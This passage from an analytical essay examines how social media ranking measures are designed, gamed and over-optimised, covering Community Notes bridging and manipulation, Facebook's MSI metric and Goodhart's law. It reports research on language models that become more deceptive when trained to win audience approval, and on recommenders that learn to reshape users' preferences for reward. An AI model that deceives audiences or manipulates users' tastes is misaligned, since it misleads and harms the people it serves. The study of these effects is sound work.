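Companies can also let people say what they want through controls, such as "see less like this", a blocked topic or a chronological feed. Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few percent of users use any control other than following accounts. One platform increased participation up to tenfold by making its controls easier to find. People who use controls are not a random sample, and some report posts to harm opponents, so platforms cap these signals or give less weight to users they do not trust.

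Defaults have a much larger effect. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. Inertia cannot explain everything, because the other 65% turned the counts back on. The share of people who really prefer hidden counts probably lies between 0.72% and 35%. With a range that wide, Meta largely decides the outcome when it picks the default, even though users can change it.

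Meta has tried to make controls easier to use. In October 2025, Instagram began testing "Your Algorithm", an editable list of topics, on Reels. It extended this to the Explore feed in April 2026 and announced it for the main feed in June. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote that people feel uneasy because "the experience is happening to them rather than being shaped by them". In October 2026, Meta announced similar controls for Facebook. People can describe in their own words what they want to see, and their recommendations change within the same session.

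These controls let users express wishes that a menu cannot, such as "local politics, but not the arguments". However, the workshop participants had already doubted in 2024 that people who ignore simple buttons would write full sentences. Social Media Today predicted that few people would use the Instagram feature, and suggested that Meta was counting on this. Meta's announcement gives no usage figures. Even high usage would not show that the controls work because, as Stray and colleagues note, controls that do nothing can still make users more satisfied, and people may fail to notice large effects from controls that work. A company would need to check whether people who use the controls later rate their feeds more highly.

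### Ranking by declared values

Topics are only part of what people care about. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) re-ranked people's X feeds by the same 19 values that Epstein and colleagues used. The values come from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as caring and concern for everyone's welfare, share a motivation, while values on opposite sides, such as caring and achievement, tend to conflict.

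A language model scores every post from 0 to 6 on each value, and the user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1. The post's total is the sum of each score multiplied by its weight. Suppose a user sets caring to 1 and wealth to −0.5. A post about volunteering that scores 5 for caring and 0 for wealth gets 5, and a post about doctors' pay that scores 2 for caring and 6 for wealth gets −1. Across 4,562 posts, the model's scores were slightly closer to the average human rating than a typical individual rater's were.

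In the first experiment, 141 Americans filled in a questionnaire about their values. The researchers then took about 270 posts from each person's feed and made two feeds of 20 posts, one in X's order and the other ranked by a value that the person held strongly. Participants identified the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They would get about the same result if they recognised the feed half the time and guessed otherwise. They identified it 89.7% of the time when the value was caring, but did no better than chance (47.1%) when it was avoiding upsetting others.

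In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one value recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed more than one. Offering all 19 sliders would give people more freedom but make it harder for them to tell whether the system had followed their instructions.

When people had all 19 sliders, the order of posts in their feeds was almost unrelated to X's order, with an average correlation of 0.06. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current ranking does not reflect the values users want to see. But shuffling the posts at random would also give a correlation near zero, so the figure does not show that the new feeds were better. The study lasted a single session and did not test whether people would be more satisfied with the new feeds or keep using them. The researchers acknowledge that people might shut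 out opposing values, and suggest limiting how far anyone can move a value from what is typical in the population.

### Whose values count

Even a perfect measure of what users value would leave other people out. Stray and colleagues note that recommenders also affect creators, platforms and non-users, and that people's interests can conflict, as when one user's freedom of expression makes another feel threatened. They compiled a list of relevant values, from usefulness and mental health to accuracy and environmental sustainability, partly through a workshop with about 40 people, almost all based in the United States. They anticipated this bias and added ideas from African philosophy and feminist ethics, but they do not present the list as universal.

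Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that the problem begins with how systems represent values. A ranking of preferences can record what someone chose but not why, as with the lawyer in Brown's example. A written list of principles leaves a language model to infer what they mean. The researchers call for "thick" models of value, which would record why something matters to a person and how it relates to her other values. These models would also separate lasting values from fads and addictions. A system with such a model might represent a user's desire for close friendships, where current systems record only that she keeps checking her messages.

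Edelman and colleagues say that their approach need not impose any one vision of a good life, and compare it to grammar, which constrains sentences without choosing what people say. The comparison is only partly convincing, because someone still has to decide which desires count as values and which as compulsions. They reply that attempts to clean up preferences already depend on such judgements, so it is better to make them openly. They admit that the approach remains mostly theoretical.

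Ranking for users' welfare sometimes means holding back items they would have clicked on, which can be criticised as paternalistic. One reply is that no ranking is neutral. In the X feeds that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected, pleasure and novelty were the most prominent values, though X had not asked users whether they wanted this. A company therefore cannot avoid choosing which values its ranking favours, but that does not justify any particular choice.

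A better reply is that the standard can come from the user, through her survey answers or the weights she sets. A system that helps her stop scrolling at the time she chose is following her own standard. This reply is weaker for surveys, because most people never answer them and the model has to predict their answers largely from other people's. Bakhshi and colleagues set their threshold for demotion so that about 60% of the items below it would get an unfavourable answer, so about 40% would not. People with unusual tastes are likely to bear more of these errors. A company can limit the damage by moving items down instead of removing them, and by letting an explicit choice, such as following an account, override the prediction.

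Stray and colleagues raise a case in which even a user's explicit choice may not determine what a system should show her. Suppose a company could infer that she has an eating disorder, and research showed that dieting videos harm people with that condition. Would it be permissible, or even obligatory, to hide those videos if she asks for them? She might rate them highly in every survey. After recovering, she might be grateful not to have seen them, but the company cannot know that in advance. The argument for intervening would therefore have to rest on medical evidence and be strong enough to justify the intrusion of inferring an illness she never disclosed.

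YouTube does not always defer to what viewers say they like. In 2021, it explained that someone may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but that it still does not want to recommend them. A survey-based measure of welfare would give those videos a high score, so a company that also cares about accuracy has to measure accuracy separately.

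## Measuring accuracy and honesty in what a system recommends

Some critics doubt that a company could measure accuracy at all. In *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 documentary, the data scientist Cathy O'Neil argues that Google cannot separate conspiracy theories from facts because it does not know what truth is and has no "proxy for truth that's better than a click" (transcript, Scraps from the Loft, 2020).

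Clicks are not necessarily the best available proxy for accuracy, even though Google may well not know what truth is. A better proxy would only have to track accuracy more closely than clicks do, which is a low standard.

Whether a proxy for epistemic integrity is adequate depends on which aspect it is supposed to track. A company could try to measure how reliable its sources are, whether each item is accurate, or whether people believe fewer false things after using the service. Good results on one measure don't guarantee good results on another. For example, accurate burglary reports can still mislead people about the burglary rate. A system can also be dishonest about why it recommends something, such as by presenting a paid placement as its best answer, and an accuracy score for the item would not reveal this. The problem is most serious for chatbots with sponsors, which a later section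 covers.

### Scoring publishers

Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) reported in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that Facebook gave news publishers secret "news ecosystem quality" scores, based on signals about the quality of their journalism. The scores usually had little influence on the feed. After the 2020 US presidential election, employees showed the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that false claims about the vote were going viral, and he agreed to give the scores more weight. According to employees, CNN, The New York Times and NPR became much more visible, while partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less visible.

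Some staff wanted to keep the change, but Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity work, told reporters that "there has never been a plan to make these permanent".

There is little public evidence about the effect. Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog, found that right-leaning pages kept their usual engagement in the 20 days after the election and got more interactions than other pages. This does not necessarily contradict the employees' account, because Media Matters counted interactions for a broad group of pages over a period that began before the change. Neither account shows whether users became better informed.

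A publisher score is available as soon as a story appears, before anyone has clicked on it, but it rates the outlet rather than the story. Suppose one outlet gets 95% of its stories right and another gets 60% right, and each publishes 100 stories. If a feed shows all 200, 22.5% of them are false. If it shows only the first outlet's stories, the false share drops to 5%, but the reader misses 60 accurate stories from the second outlet, and the first outlet's five false stories get the same boost as its accurate ones. The score also doesn't cover posts by people who aren't publishers.

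Someone also has to decide which outlets are reliable, and many people will not trust that decision. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, cite a 2019 survey in which about half of Americans thought fact-checkers were biased. Outsiders could not check Facebook's scores for bias because of the company's secrecy.

### How Community Notes finds agreement

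Community Notes, X's fact-checking system, relies on users. Contributors write short notes on posts that may be misleading, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). When Twitter launched the system as Birdwatch in 2021, a note appeared if a large enough share of raters found it helpful (84%, according to Bertani and colleagues). But raters tended to approve notes from their own political side, so an organised faction could get its notes shown.

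On 28 February 2022, Twitter replaced this rule with bridging, which means ranking by approval from people who usually disagree with one another. *Birdwatch* (2022) introduced the model, and Meta now uses the same kind. It treats each rating as a sum:

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

- r is the rating that the model expects rater u to give note n.
- μ is the average level of ratings across the whole system.
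- i_u is how generous the rater is compared with other raters.
- i_n is how helpful the note is once the model has allowed for everyone's viewpoint.
- f_u is the rater's position on a line of viewpoints, and f_n is the note's position on the same line. Their product is positive if rater and note are on the same side of the middle, and negative if they are on opposite sides.

The system chooses the values that best fit all the ratings at once. It infers positions from who has agreed with whom, without labels for who is on the left or the right. X shows a note only if i_n is above a threshold, typically 0.40, and the note's position is not too far from the middle.

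A small example shows why this differs from counting votes. Let μ be 0.5 and i_u be 0 for everyone, and leave out regularisation, the penalty that pulls estimates towards zero when there is little data. Eight raters are on one side (f_u = 1) and two are on the other (f_u = −1). All eight find a note helpful and the other two do not, so the model has to satisfy two equations:

0.5 + i_n + f_n = 1

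0.5 + i_n − f_n = 0

The solution is i_n = 0 and f_n = 0.5. The raters' viewpoints account for all of the note's support, so the note stays hidden despite 80% approval. If all ten raters approve, the right-hand side of both equations is 1, so i_n = 0.5 and f_n = 0, and X shows the note. The table adds two cases in between.

| Approval on the larger side | Approval on the smaller side | Overall approval | i_n | Shown? |
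|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | 0 | No |
| 8 of 8 | 1 of 2 | 90% | 0.25 | No |
| 7 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 90% | 0.44 | Yes |
| 8 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 100% | 0.50 | Yes |

The two middle notes have the same overall approval, and the old rule would have shown both. In this simple case, i_n equals the average of the two sides' approval rates minus 0.5, so the size of each side doesn't affect it. If another 8,000 people on the larger side approved the first note, its i_n would still be 0. No amount of one-sided support can get a note past the threshold, so the threshold is a limit in the sense of the earlier tax example.

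The real system is stricter than the example because it penalises i_n five times as heavily as the viewpoint terms, according to *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026). When either a note's quality or its raters' shared viewpoint could explain its support, the model therefore tends to attribute the support to the viewpoint.

### What the strict rule costs

Most Community Notes are not published. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) counted 1.85 million notes on X up to January 2025. Although 59.7% of individual ratings were "helpful", only 7.9% of notes had reached helpful status, and 88.1% were still waiting for more ratings. Meta reports that it publishes about 6% of its notes.

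The notes that do appear are often late. On average, X displays a note 26 hours after the post, while Bertani and colleagues give the half-life of reposts as about 6 hours. If reposting fades at a steady rate, about 95% of it is over by the time the note appears. De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) analysed a year of X's data in *The Trust-Consensus Paradox* and concluded that the features that make Community Notes credible also make it less effective on polarising topics.

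A missing note is therefore almost no evidence of whether a post is accurate, but readers may take it as a sign that the post is accurate. Andreou and Sirivianos cite an experiment in which putting warnings on some false headlines made the ones without warnings seem more accurate.

Limited evidence suggests that bridging picks better notes than majority voting. Bertani and colleagues asked ten independent evaluators to judge 80 notes from before the 2022 change to bridging and 80 from after it. The later notes scored higher on average (28.8 against 15.5), but the difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.155). Contributors became less divided along partisan lines after the change, though they rated one another's notes more negatively. Other things at Twitter changed in the same months, so the new rule may not have caused these differences.

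### When agreement and truth differ

Even a perfect bridging system would measure agreement rather than truth. A true note about sea level rise, for example, would stay hidden if one side rejected it, and a false note could pass if both sides shared the mistake.

The system can also misjudge agreement. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated ratings, where they knew the true helpfulness and bias of every note. Except in the first row of the table, each simulation had 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with about as many ratings per note as on X.

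| Simulated conditions | Helpful notes withheld | Share of published notes that were unhelpful |
|---|---|---|
| Every rater rates every note, no polarisation | 1.3% | 7.0% |
| Raters vary greatly in generosity | Over 80% | Lower than with similar raters |
| Notes are highly polarised | Over 40% | Almost 80% |
| About 12% of raters always mark down helpful notes | 100% | 100% |

The first row suggests that the formula works well with plenty of ratings, and that much of the trouble comes from having too few. With realistic numbers of ratings, the system withheld more than 40% of helpful notes even when all raters were honest. The "almost 80%" figure may overstate the problem, because Truong and colleagues count a note as helpful only if its true values would pass X's rule. That rule also excludes notes with a strong viewpoint, so some of the "unhelpful" notes might be informative but one-sided.

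The last row describes a filter that fails suddenly. X's code removes raters who keep disagreeing with the consensus, which catches most bad raters while they are rare. At around 12% of raters, bad raters begin to shape the consensus themselves and the filter stops working, even if they don't coordinate. If they do coordinate, 5–20% of raters can block helpful notes of a particular viewpoint.

### Manipulation in practice

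Something like this has already happened on a small scale. Columbia University's Tow Center reported in Columbia Journalism Review that Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers, asked its followers to rate a note as unhelpful after it corrected a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note had reached helpful status in about three hours and lost it about a day later. Other raters might also have changed their minds, but the Tow Center found at least twenty more such appeals from this channel and another.

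Coordinated raters can also raise a note's score. Selvam and colleagues estimated that, among notes on X with at least ten ratings and a below-median score, fewer than ten additional ratings could lift up to 10.7% over the threshold. The approval would appear to come from opposing sides even though one group controlled it. Four of the researchers work on Community Notes, and they say X has since deployed countermeasures.

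Neither study measures how often manipulation succeeds on X today. Both concentrate on the core model, but the full system has further defences. For example, it detects groups of accounts that rate together, and it delays showing a provisionally helpful note while it collects more ratings.

Outsiders can find these weaknesses because X publishes the code and, after a 48-hour delay, the ratings. Truong and colleagues had to use X's version because neither Meta nor TikTok gives access to its data or algorithms. Publishing a measure helps people who want to game it, but it also lets users check whether a company ranks things as it claims. Facebook kept its publisher scores secret, which made them harder to game or check.

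### More than one kind of disagreement

X's model places everyone on a single line, which mostly corresponds to the political left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted a two-dimensional version to 212.9 million ratings and found that the second dimension improved predictions of ratings not used to fit the model, while a third added little. They interpret the second dimension as trust in institutions, such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets.

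Suppose two conservatives rate a note that cites a public health agency, and only one of them trusts the agency. If both find the note helpful, they have agreed despite a real difference in trust. But a model that places raters on a single left-right line puts them at the same point, so it doesn't count their agreement as bridging a divide.

Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5% of those nearest the middle of the second dimension but only 11.7% of those furthest from it. Adding the dimension to X's model would not necessarily get the unpublished notes published. They also had low i_n scores in the two-dimensional version, and some may be less helpful. Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether X should show them. If X required agreement across both divides, it could publish even fewer notes.

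The main problem in smaller languages is a shortage of raters. X publishes 7.76% of notes written in Greek, compared with 10.85% of all notes. Adjusting for the number of ratings each note received raises the Greek figure to 11.68%.

### Language models as raters

Language models could help with the shortage, because they can rate every note within seconds in any major language. Selvam and colleagues trained a model to predict a note's i_n and f_n from its text alone, with moderate accuracy. A platform could use these predictions to decide which notes human raters should see first.

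But this model did not read the post that the note was about or open the note's links, so it could not check whether the note was true. It learned what approved notes tend to look like. Selvam and colleagues point out that the values it was trained to predict are outputs of the scoring algorithm, not objective facts about a note's quality. If human raters miss the same problems, a model trained on their ratings will probably miss them too.

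A platform could instead ask a language model to check the claim against evidence. This would avoid relying on past approval, but the platform would have to assume that the model's mistakes are not systematic. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority verdict will be right 94% of the time, but five copies of an equally accurate model that all make the same mistakes will still be right only 80% of the time, even though they all agree. Asking the copies to answer as a Democrat and as a Republican wouldn't solve this, because the answers would only be the model's predictions of what each side thinks. Those predictions are likely to be least reliable in a new dispute, when human ratings are also scarcest.

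### Measuring what people come to believe

Publisher scores and notes evaluate content, while a third method evaluates its effect on the reader. The psychologist Jason Burton has proposed "intelligence-based ranking", which promotes posts likely to change people's beliefs in ways that make a group's combined judgement more accurate. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen tested a simple version in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2024) and published the experiment in final form at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction in April 2026.

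First, 500 Americans, half recruited as liberals and half as conservatives, were asked to vote 72 short argumentative posts up or down or pass on them. The posts covered six topics. Three were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity, and three were predictions, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs on each topic on a scale from 0 to 100, read three posts about it selected by one of five rules, and stated their beliefs again.

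| Ranking rule | Posts shown |
|---|---|
| Random | Any three |
| Engagement | Most votes, whether up or down |
| Personalised engagement | Most upvotes from the reader's own political side |
| Bridging | Most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes |
| Intelligence-based | Most upvotes from the other side plus passes from the reader's own side |

The last rule is meant to show people good arguments that their own side has overlooked. It never uses the correct answer, which nobody knew at the time.

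Burton and colleagues measured accuracy in two ways, as the squared error of the group's average answer (collective error) and as the average of each person's squared error (individual error). July 2023 did turn out to be the hottest, so the correct answer was 100. Suppose two readers start at 40 and 80. Their average is 60, so the collective error is 40², or 1,600, and the individual error is (60² + 20²)/2, or 2,000. If both move to 60, the individual error falls to 1,600 but the collective error does not change. If they move to 50 and 90 instead, they disagree as much as before, but the collective error falls to 900 and the individual error to 1,300. A company that rewarded only lower individual error could therefore improve its score just by getting readers to agree, even if their average answer came no closer to the truth.

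The researchers repeatedly drew groups of 100 participants and compared how much their beliefs had improved. The table shows how often groups with intelligence-based feeds improved more than groups with each of the other feeds. A figure of 50% would mean no difference.

| Intelligence-based ranking compared with | Better on collective accuracy | Better on individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 67% | 80% |
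| Personalised engagement | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging | 57% | 59% |
| Engagement | 17% | 25% |

The rule designed for accuracy beat three alternatives but lost heavily to plain engagement. Readers in the plain engagement group found the posts less civil and more emotional than any other group did. Bridging also had mixed results on the opinion topics, producing more consensus than personalised engagement in 65% of comparisons but more than random posts in only 35%.

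Personalised engagement, the rule closest to what large platforms use, did worst on both accuracy and consensus. But its readers rated their posts more insightful than any other group did, and gave them the most upvotes. A platform that surveyed these readers would have concluded that the most misleading feed was the best. This is evidence that a company cannot rely on satisfaction surveys to measure accuracy, and it is stronger than the flat-Earth example.

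The ranking of the five rules is much less certain. The accuracy results rest on three predictions, the effects varied greatly by topic, and each rule had only about 200 readers. Drawing thousands of groups from the same 200 people adds no new evidence. Participants also had to read whatever they were given, while real users can leave. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026), co-author Philipp Lorenz-Spreen acknowledges that an algorithm for better discussion has little value if people abandon the platform. A later section covers tests of bridging on live feeds.

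Measuring beliefs is too slow to help a system choose the next post, because people have to answer questions twice and the correct answers may not be known for months. It would work better in a holdout, where a company asks people with and without a new ranking the same factual and forecasting questions, then compares their errors once the answers are known. This could detect the burglary problem, which no score for a single post can. The company could also use it to check whether giving more weight to publisher scores or bridging leaves people better informed.

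## What goes wrong when the new measure is optimised

A company usually tests a better measure, such as predicted survey answers or agreement across political divides, on posts that an older ranking selected. Once the system ranks posts by the new measure, it selects whatever scores highest, including posts that score well for the wrong reasons. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The measure can fail because it leaves out something important, because the people who make content adapt to it, or because the system changes the users whose reactions it records.

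### An incomplete measure

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a version of Goodhart's law for objectives that leave something out. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a system maximises an objective that covers only some of them. They assume that:

- the person is better off with more of any attribute;
- the attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another;
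- the objective rises with each attribute it covers;
- the system raises the objective as far as it can go.

If the system settles in a final state, every attribute the measure omits will be at its lowest possible value. If one were not, the system could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the measure includes.

The paper's example is a recommender whose designer's utility is the sum of four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The example represents users' limited attention by capping the sum of the attributes' squares at 100, so each further unit of an attribute uses more of that limit than the last. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the recommender's objective is only revenue plus engagement quality. The table follows one possible path, with invented starting values and a minimum of zero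 for each attribute.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Objective | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation raises utility at first, because the designer started with very little revenue or good engagement. After utility peaks, further optimisation raises the objective but lowers utility, and the last 1% gain in the objective removes 12% of the utility.

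A second theorem shows that if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, utility will drop below any given level, whichever attributes the designer chose to measure. This requires that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, which is true, for example, when every attribute has steeply diminishing returns.

Real feeds only partly fit these assumptions. A recommender can choose only from posts that exist, and engineers often change the weights long before the system reaches an extreme. Quality and retention also sometimes rise together, as in the table's first two rows. The theorem therefore shows which way a fixed, incomplete objective will eventually push a feed, but not how soon a particular platform will pass its best point.

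Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two repairs. The first is to forbid the system from changing attributes the objective omits, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. But the designer would need to detect changes in a large and partly unknown set of attributes.

The second is to keep revising the objective to cover whatever matters most at the moment. In the example, the designer should begin with revenue and engagement quality, then stop or change the objective when all four attributes reach 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such revision can guarantee improvement if the system moves slowly enough for people to react and never lowers an omitted attribute unless doing so improves the objective. The best point is hard to notice because the objective shows no sign of trouble there, and well-being is the outcome that companies' surveys are least able to detect.

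An objective can also fail by rewarding a means to an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a system can reach a valuable goal only through an intermediate step, and must then wait a long time before it can try again. If the objective gives even a small reward for being at the intermediate step, the system gets more reward by staying there forever.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

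In 2018, Facebook made comments a target because they can help people build closer friendships. Hagey and Horwitz reconstruct the change from internal documents in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a 2021 Wall Street Journal investigation. That January, Mark Zuckerberg told product managers to change their goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with people, and said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall.

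The documents also show a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, people had been posting less about their own lives for years, and staff feared that users would eventually leave. In a training video, an employee mentioned the company's "ethical duty" and then gave the business reason: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

Facebook called the new objective "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and measured it in points.

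| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. An angry comment could earn as many points as an affectionate one. A BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" received 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant, the comments were together worth as much as 480,000 likes before multipliers.

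BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that autumn that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He had an interest in the matter, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But political parties also complained to Facebook's researchers. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

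The parties gave these explanations themselves, and they may have become more negative for other reasons. A Facebook spokesman pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. Still, Facebook's data scientists concluded that giving reshares a heavy weight was amplifying angry voices, and found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

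The change worked by the company's main measures. In tests in August 2018, time spent fell as predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. In repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse, but Cunningham and colleagues cite a holdout test from the same year, in which the change increased the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%. The 100,000-person survey mentioned earlier found no difference in well-being.

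These results cannot show whether the change did harm, because people in the holdout saw posts by the same publishers and parties as everyone else. If a Polish party made its posts more negative, it did so for both groups.

### Facebook's repairs

Facebook's first fixes were demotions, which reduced the scores of posts its systems classified as bad. Nieman Lab (2021), summarising a Washington Post investigation, reported that a demotion could cut a post's score in half. But some posts had scores as high as a billion, so halving those scores still left the posts at the top of the feed. A limit on a post's position would have avoided this problem.

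Changing the weights worked better. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry emojis were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. The emoji had counted five times as much as a like. When the company eventually cut its weight to zero, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active as before.

Staff also wanted to change "downstream MSI", which raised a post's rank if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. Facebook reduced its effect on political and health posts in spring 2020, after tests showed that doing so limited false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then proposed extending the change to other topics. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Two years earlier,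 Facebook had said it was introducing MSI to improve well-being, but now a material drop in MSI would be a reason to reject a change that could limit false content.

In 2021, Facebook went further and stopped counting predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. Two other platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they also modify their ranking for political and health content. This change reduces the reward for provoking arguments, but only on topics the company singles out, so a celebrity gossip page would still be rewarded for starting one.

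### Choosing weights when producers respond

Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, propose judging each kind of user action by three criteria when choosing weights like Facebook's 1, 5 and 30:

- Faithfulness to value is how much more likely a user is to take the action on an item she would value on reflection than on one she would value less.
- Noise is the uncertainty in the system's prediction of the action, which is greater when there is little data.
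- Resistance to gaming is how costly it is for producers to provoke the action without making the item any better.

In their model, two producers compete for one user's attention, and the user benefits if the better item ranks first. The best weights for the user are proportional to faithfulness divided by the variance of the prediction:

weight of an action ∝ faithfulness / variance

Suppose a favourable survey answer has a faithfulness of 0.6 and a variance of 0.4, and a like has a faithfulness of 0.3 and a variance of 0.1. The best weights are then in the ratio 1.5 to 3, so the like gets twice the weight of the survey answer despite being half as faithful. Ranking by either prediction alone would put the better item first 75% of the time. Weights proportional to faithfulness would raise this to 79%, and the best weights to 83%. A company with a good survey but few answers should therefore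 not automatically give the survey the most weight.

Milli, Pierson and Garg tested the formula on data from about 70 million links shared on Facebook. They assumed that a "love" reaction showed that a user valued a link, and measured the faithfulness of other reactions by their correlation with love reactions. They then used each month's data to choose weights for ranking the next month's most-viewed links. Their weights produced more value by this definition, less misinformation and better sources than either Facebook's weights at the time or weights based on faithfulness alone. However, users never saw these rankings, and publishers had no chance to adapt to them.

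In the model, both producers put the same effort into gaming the ranking, so their efforts cancel out, the order stays the same and the user loses nothing. Only the producers are worse off, because they waste effort keeping up with each other. Resistance to gaming therefore matters when choosing weights to benefit producers, but not when choosing them to benefit users.

This follows from the assumption that producers can change how people react to an item without changing its value. The Polish party, however, changed the posts themselves by making them more negative. If two parties both switch to attacks, neither gains an advantage over the other, but readers see more attacks. For political content, then, protecting users is another strong reason for a company to choose signals that are hard to game. The same applies to Community Notes, where coordinated raters can imitate agreement between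 opposing sides.

Resistance to gaming is hard to measure in practice. Milli, Pierson and Garg note that experiments on producers can interfere with experiments on users. A company can change its weights regularly as producers adapt, but producers will then adapt to the new weights.

### When language models write for an audience

Publishers on Facebook took months to learn what the new ranking rewarded, whereas a language model can learn this in a single training run. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions of a message, and another language model played 20 people who said which version they preferred and why. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning messages and, in one method, also on the simulated people's reasons. They instructed the models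 to stay truthful.

The table gives the share of messages that a separate model flagged as harmful before and after training with the audience's reasons.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
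| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The problem became more common in nine of ten comparisons. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description had not mentioned the material. In another, it changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

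El and Zou emphasise relative increases, such as 188.6% more disinformation in Qwen's posts, but the absolute changes are mostly small. Winning an audience doesn't always require deception, since Llama's posts became more popular with the simulated audience and contained less disinformation. Deception can also increase without improving results. With a simpler method that used only the winning messages, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose from 0.9% to 1.4% while its success with customers barely changed.

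The audience was simulated, but El and Zou also showed real people pairs of sales pitches by Llama. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive to people, but it does not test whether the false claims were the reason.

El and Zou call for stronger governance and for tests for more kinds of harm during training. A platform could test its own models this way, but it cannot control how a campaign or a seller trains theirs. It can still make false posts less rewarding by ranking them lower, if it can identify them.

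### Systems that change what people want

A feed can also raise its score by changing the user. A system trained only to get the next click is not rewarded for setting up clicks next month. But companies increasingly use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise total reward over time.

Suppose a user with broad interests clicks on 4 items a day in a varied feed. If the system shows her only one genre, she clicks on 2 a day for 20 days, then grows fond of the genre and clicks on 8 a day. A system optimised for today's clicks would keep the varied feed. A system optimised for clicks over 100 days would choose the narrow feed, which gets 680 clicks while the varied one gets 400. It would do this without being programmed to change her tastes. Some tastes are easier to satisfy, perhaps because there is more content for them or because people who have them are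 more predictable.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose checking, before a company releases a recommender, how it would shift users' preferences. They use records of past choices to train a model of how users' preferences change, then simulate users with the new recommender. They compare the results with users' initial preferences and with the "natural" preferences users would develop if the system showed them random items.

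The penalised objective rates the items that users choose by their current, initial and natural preferences, then adds up the three ratings. A system can no longer score well by giving people new tastes and then satisfying them, because the old tastes still count. The researchers tested this on simulated users who became more predictable when they acquired certain tastes.

| Recommender | Rating by current preferences | Rating by initial preferences | Rating by natural preferences |
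|---|---|---|---|
| Looks only at the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

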